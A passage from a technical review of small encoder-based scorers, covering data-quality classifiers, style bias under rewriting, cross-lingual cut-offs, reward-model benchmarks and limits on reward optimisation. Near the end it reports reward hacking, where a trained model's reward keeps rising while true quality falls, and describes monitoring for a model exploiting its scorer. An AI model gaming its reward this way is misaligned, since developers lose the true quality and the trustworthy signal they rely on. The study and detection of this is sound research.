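The last column counts pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting and reached the usual cut-off of 3 afterwards. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, slightly more than the results section does. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined.

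Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. The score for a review of a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when its first-person account ("I made this yesterday") was rewritten as an impersonal one with a heading. The score for a lesson on binary code, which was already written as teaching material, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

Part of the rise may be legitimate. The grading instructions for FineWeb-Edu give credit for coherent text and a clear writing style, so a tidier page deserves a somewhat higher grade. But it is hard to see how the tea review could deserve two extra points for use in schools. Knowing whether people also preferred the rewritten pages would show how much of the rise is an error, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report this.

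To find out whether the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, shared the problem, the researchers had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the same instructions. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so this gap does not estimate how much Llama overrates the web as a whole.

They also spread the sample evenly over Llama's grades from 0 to 5, which can produce a gap by itself. The sample's average grade is then 2.5, while FineWeb-Edu's average on random pages is about 1.2. If Llama and people had the same average over the whole web, but people's ratings rose by only 0.6 for each point in Llama's grade, people would give this sample an average of $1.2+0.6\times1.3$, or about 2.0, half a point below Llama's. The general bias could therefore be much smaller than 0.77.

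A developer can repeat the test with about 200 texts. A language model rewrites each one in two or three styles, and people rate the originals and the rewrites without knowing which is which. The scorer fails if rewriting changes its scores clearly more than it changes people's ratings, or if rewriting raises the scores of many poor texts above the cut-off. A natural remedy is to add rewritten poor texts to the training data with their original low ratings.

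Formatting can affect a scorer's accuracy even on a task as narrow as checking an answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one encoder on answers that ended with a fixed "Final answer" line and another on free-form answers. When both checked free-form answers to questions about a passage, the first was right 84.3% of the time and the second 91.6%.

### Carrying a cut-off to new domains and languages

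The last test is whether a cut-off still means the same thing on a new kind of text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French web pages. It ranked the pages much as a classifier trained on French did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. But 90% of the pages scored below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cut-off borrowed from another classifier could discard nearly everything.

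In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more than 100 languages without having to collect examples of good text in each one. They translated about five million web pages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. The network takes vectors from mmBERT, a multilingual encoder whose weights stay fixed, as its input.

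They then trained language models on the highest-scoring 10% of pages in each language. A one-billion-parameter model trained on pages chosen by the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier averaged 41.4% on a set of benchmarks. The same model averaged 38.5% when trained on unfiltered text and 41.2% when trained with the strongest earlier filter, which, unlike the adapted classifier, needs examples from each language. With an eight-billion-parameter model, filtering affected only the last stage of training, and all the filters gave results within about half a point of using no filter.

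For languages missing from its training data, the classifier still scored encyclopedia articles above ordinary web pages, but its scores were lower overall. This is weaker evidence that it measures quality than it seems, because a language model wrote the articles in an encyclopedic style, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that the English classifier rewards that style even when the content stays the same. A second check is more convincing. It compared the classifier's scores with those of three language-model judges on web pages in rarer languages, and all but two correlations were positive.

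Keeping the top 10% in every language avoids a common cut-off, but it assumes that every language has the same share of good text. If 20% of the pages in one language are good and 2% in another, then even with a perfect ranking, half of the good pages in the first language would be discarded and 80% of the pages kept in the second would be poor. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares other ways to adapt a filter to a new language, such as placing the cut-off the same number of standard deviations from the average as in English. None of these rules can detect that one language really has better text than another.

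A developer needs new ratings to tell whether the cut-off still works in a new domain or language. People rate 100 texts that the scorer accepts there, and the developer compares the share they also accept with the share on familiar text. When that share is about 80%, the margin of error is eight percentage points, and a larger drop means the cut-off has to change. People also need to rate some rejected texts, because ratings of accepted texts alone wouldn't show that the cut-off is too strict.

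### How far small encoders get

The best results for small encoders come from narrow tasks. Pan trained separate ModernBERT specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, where the safety tests check that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The table shows accuracy on *RewardBench*:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
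| Three base specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| One large generalist | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama3-SteerLM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The large specialists also come close to the 70-billion-parameter model on safety. Pan suspects that they trail on chat because large language models benefit from earlier training on conversations. Training the chat specialist on conversations beforehand raised its score to 83.9%, which supports this explanation. Even the small specialists beat the large generalist on average, which is evidence for using several narrow scorers rather than one general one.

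Pan's models can't score a text on its own, and they haven't been tested on the harder *RewardBench 2*. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025, the smallest open one had three billion parameters and scored 74.7%.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' encoder, BERT-as-a-Judge, does better on its easier task of checking answers against a reference. They compared it with text-matching rules and with language models that answered "True" or "False". These are average accuracies over the tasks in each group:

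| Judge | Parameters | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | none | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-3, no extra training | 600 million | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3, same training data | 600 million | 92.6% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 14 billion | 98.0% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 210 million | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |

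The encoder matches language models up to about 70 times its size and takes 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop's processor. It also beats a decoder three times its size trained on the same data. Two GPU hours of training on 100,000 examples were enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were wrong. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam, five weak judges all scored between 85.2% and 85.3%, probably because about 85% of the answers were wrong and these judges rejected nearly all of them. The encoder's 92.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the text-matching rules scored 91.6%.

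A scorer of essays or open-ended chat has no reference to check against, so Pan's chat results are a better guide to what it can achieve.

### What each use demands

Picking the best of several responses requires only the right order within a prompt, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out. A benchmark that tests ordering should therefore predict how well a scorer picks, and Malik and colleagues found that it does. Across 113 reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other benchmarks, where each model chose from 16 responses per prompt.

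The link may be weaker for personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results. However, the reported values appear to come from only six models, far too few to establish such a correlation.

A scorer used as a filter needs a reliable cut-off, so it has to pass the tests of comparability, style and transfer as well as order. Calibration matters most near the cut-off. If the filter keeps everything above 0.6, a text that should score 0.9 but gets 0.8 is still kept, but texts that should score 0.5 and get 0.65 are kept wrongly, and the filter can tolerate only a few of those.

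Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a scorer. The scores must differ enough to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the scorer must still correctly rank texts that training has pushed towards high scores. A fixed test set can't check this, because the model being trained learns to write texts that the set doesn't contain.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a scorer will work in training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on *RewardBench 2* gave similarly good results. Some with higher scores did worse because they came from a different base model than the model being trained. An encoder always comes from a different base model than the decoder it trains, but Malik and colleagues didn't test one, so the size of this risk is unknown.

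*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how such training fails. A language model learned to answer medical questions, with its score on a list of criteria as the reward, while a separate benchmark measured true quality. The reward and true quality both rose at first, but true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell to about 28%, while the reward kept climbing to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a scorer can withstand, given the number of comparisons in its training data. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

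$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among the responses, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fraction $p$ describes how much comparisons for one prompt help with another. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Only more comparisons can, and they raise it slowly. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by just 38%.

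To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained small scorers, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. Each scorer then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest scorer, the predicted curve fitted the highest true quality reached with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted finished responses but didn't train a language model, and such training could expose weaknesses in the scorer that selection doesn't.

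No test run before training is conclusive, so a developer has to keep testing the scorer while the language model trains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well the scorer agrees with an independent measure of quality. For a text scorer, that means having people rate a fresh sample of responses every few hundred steps. If the average score rises while the correlation between scores and ratings falls, the model is exploiting the scorer, and the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.
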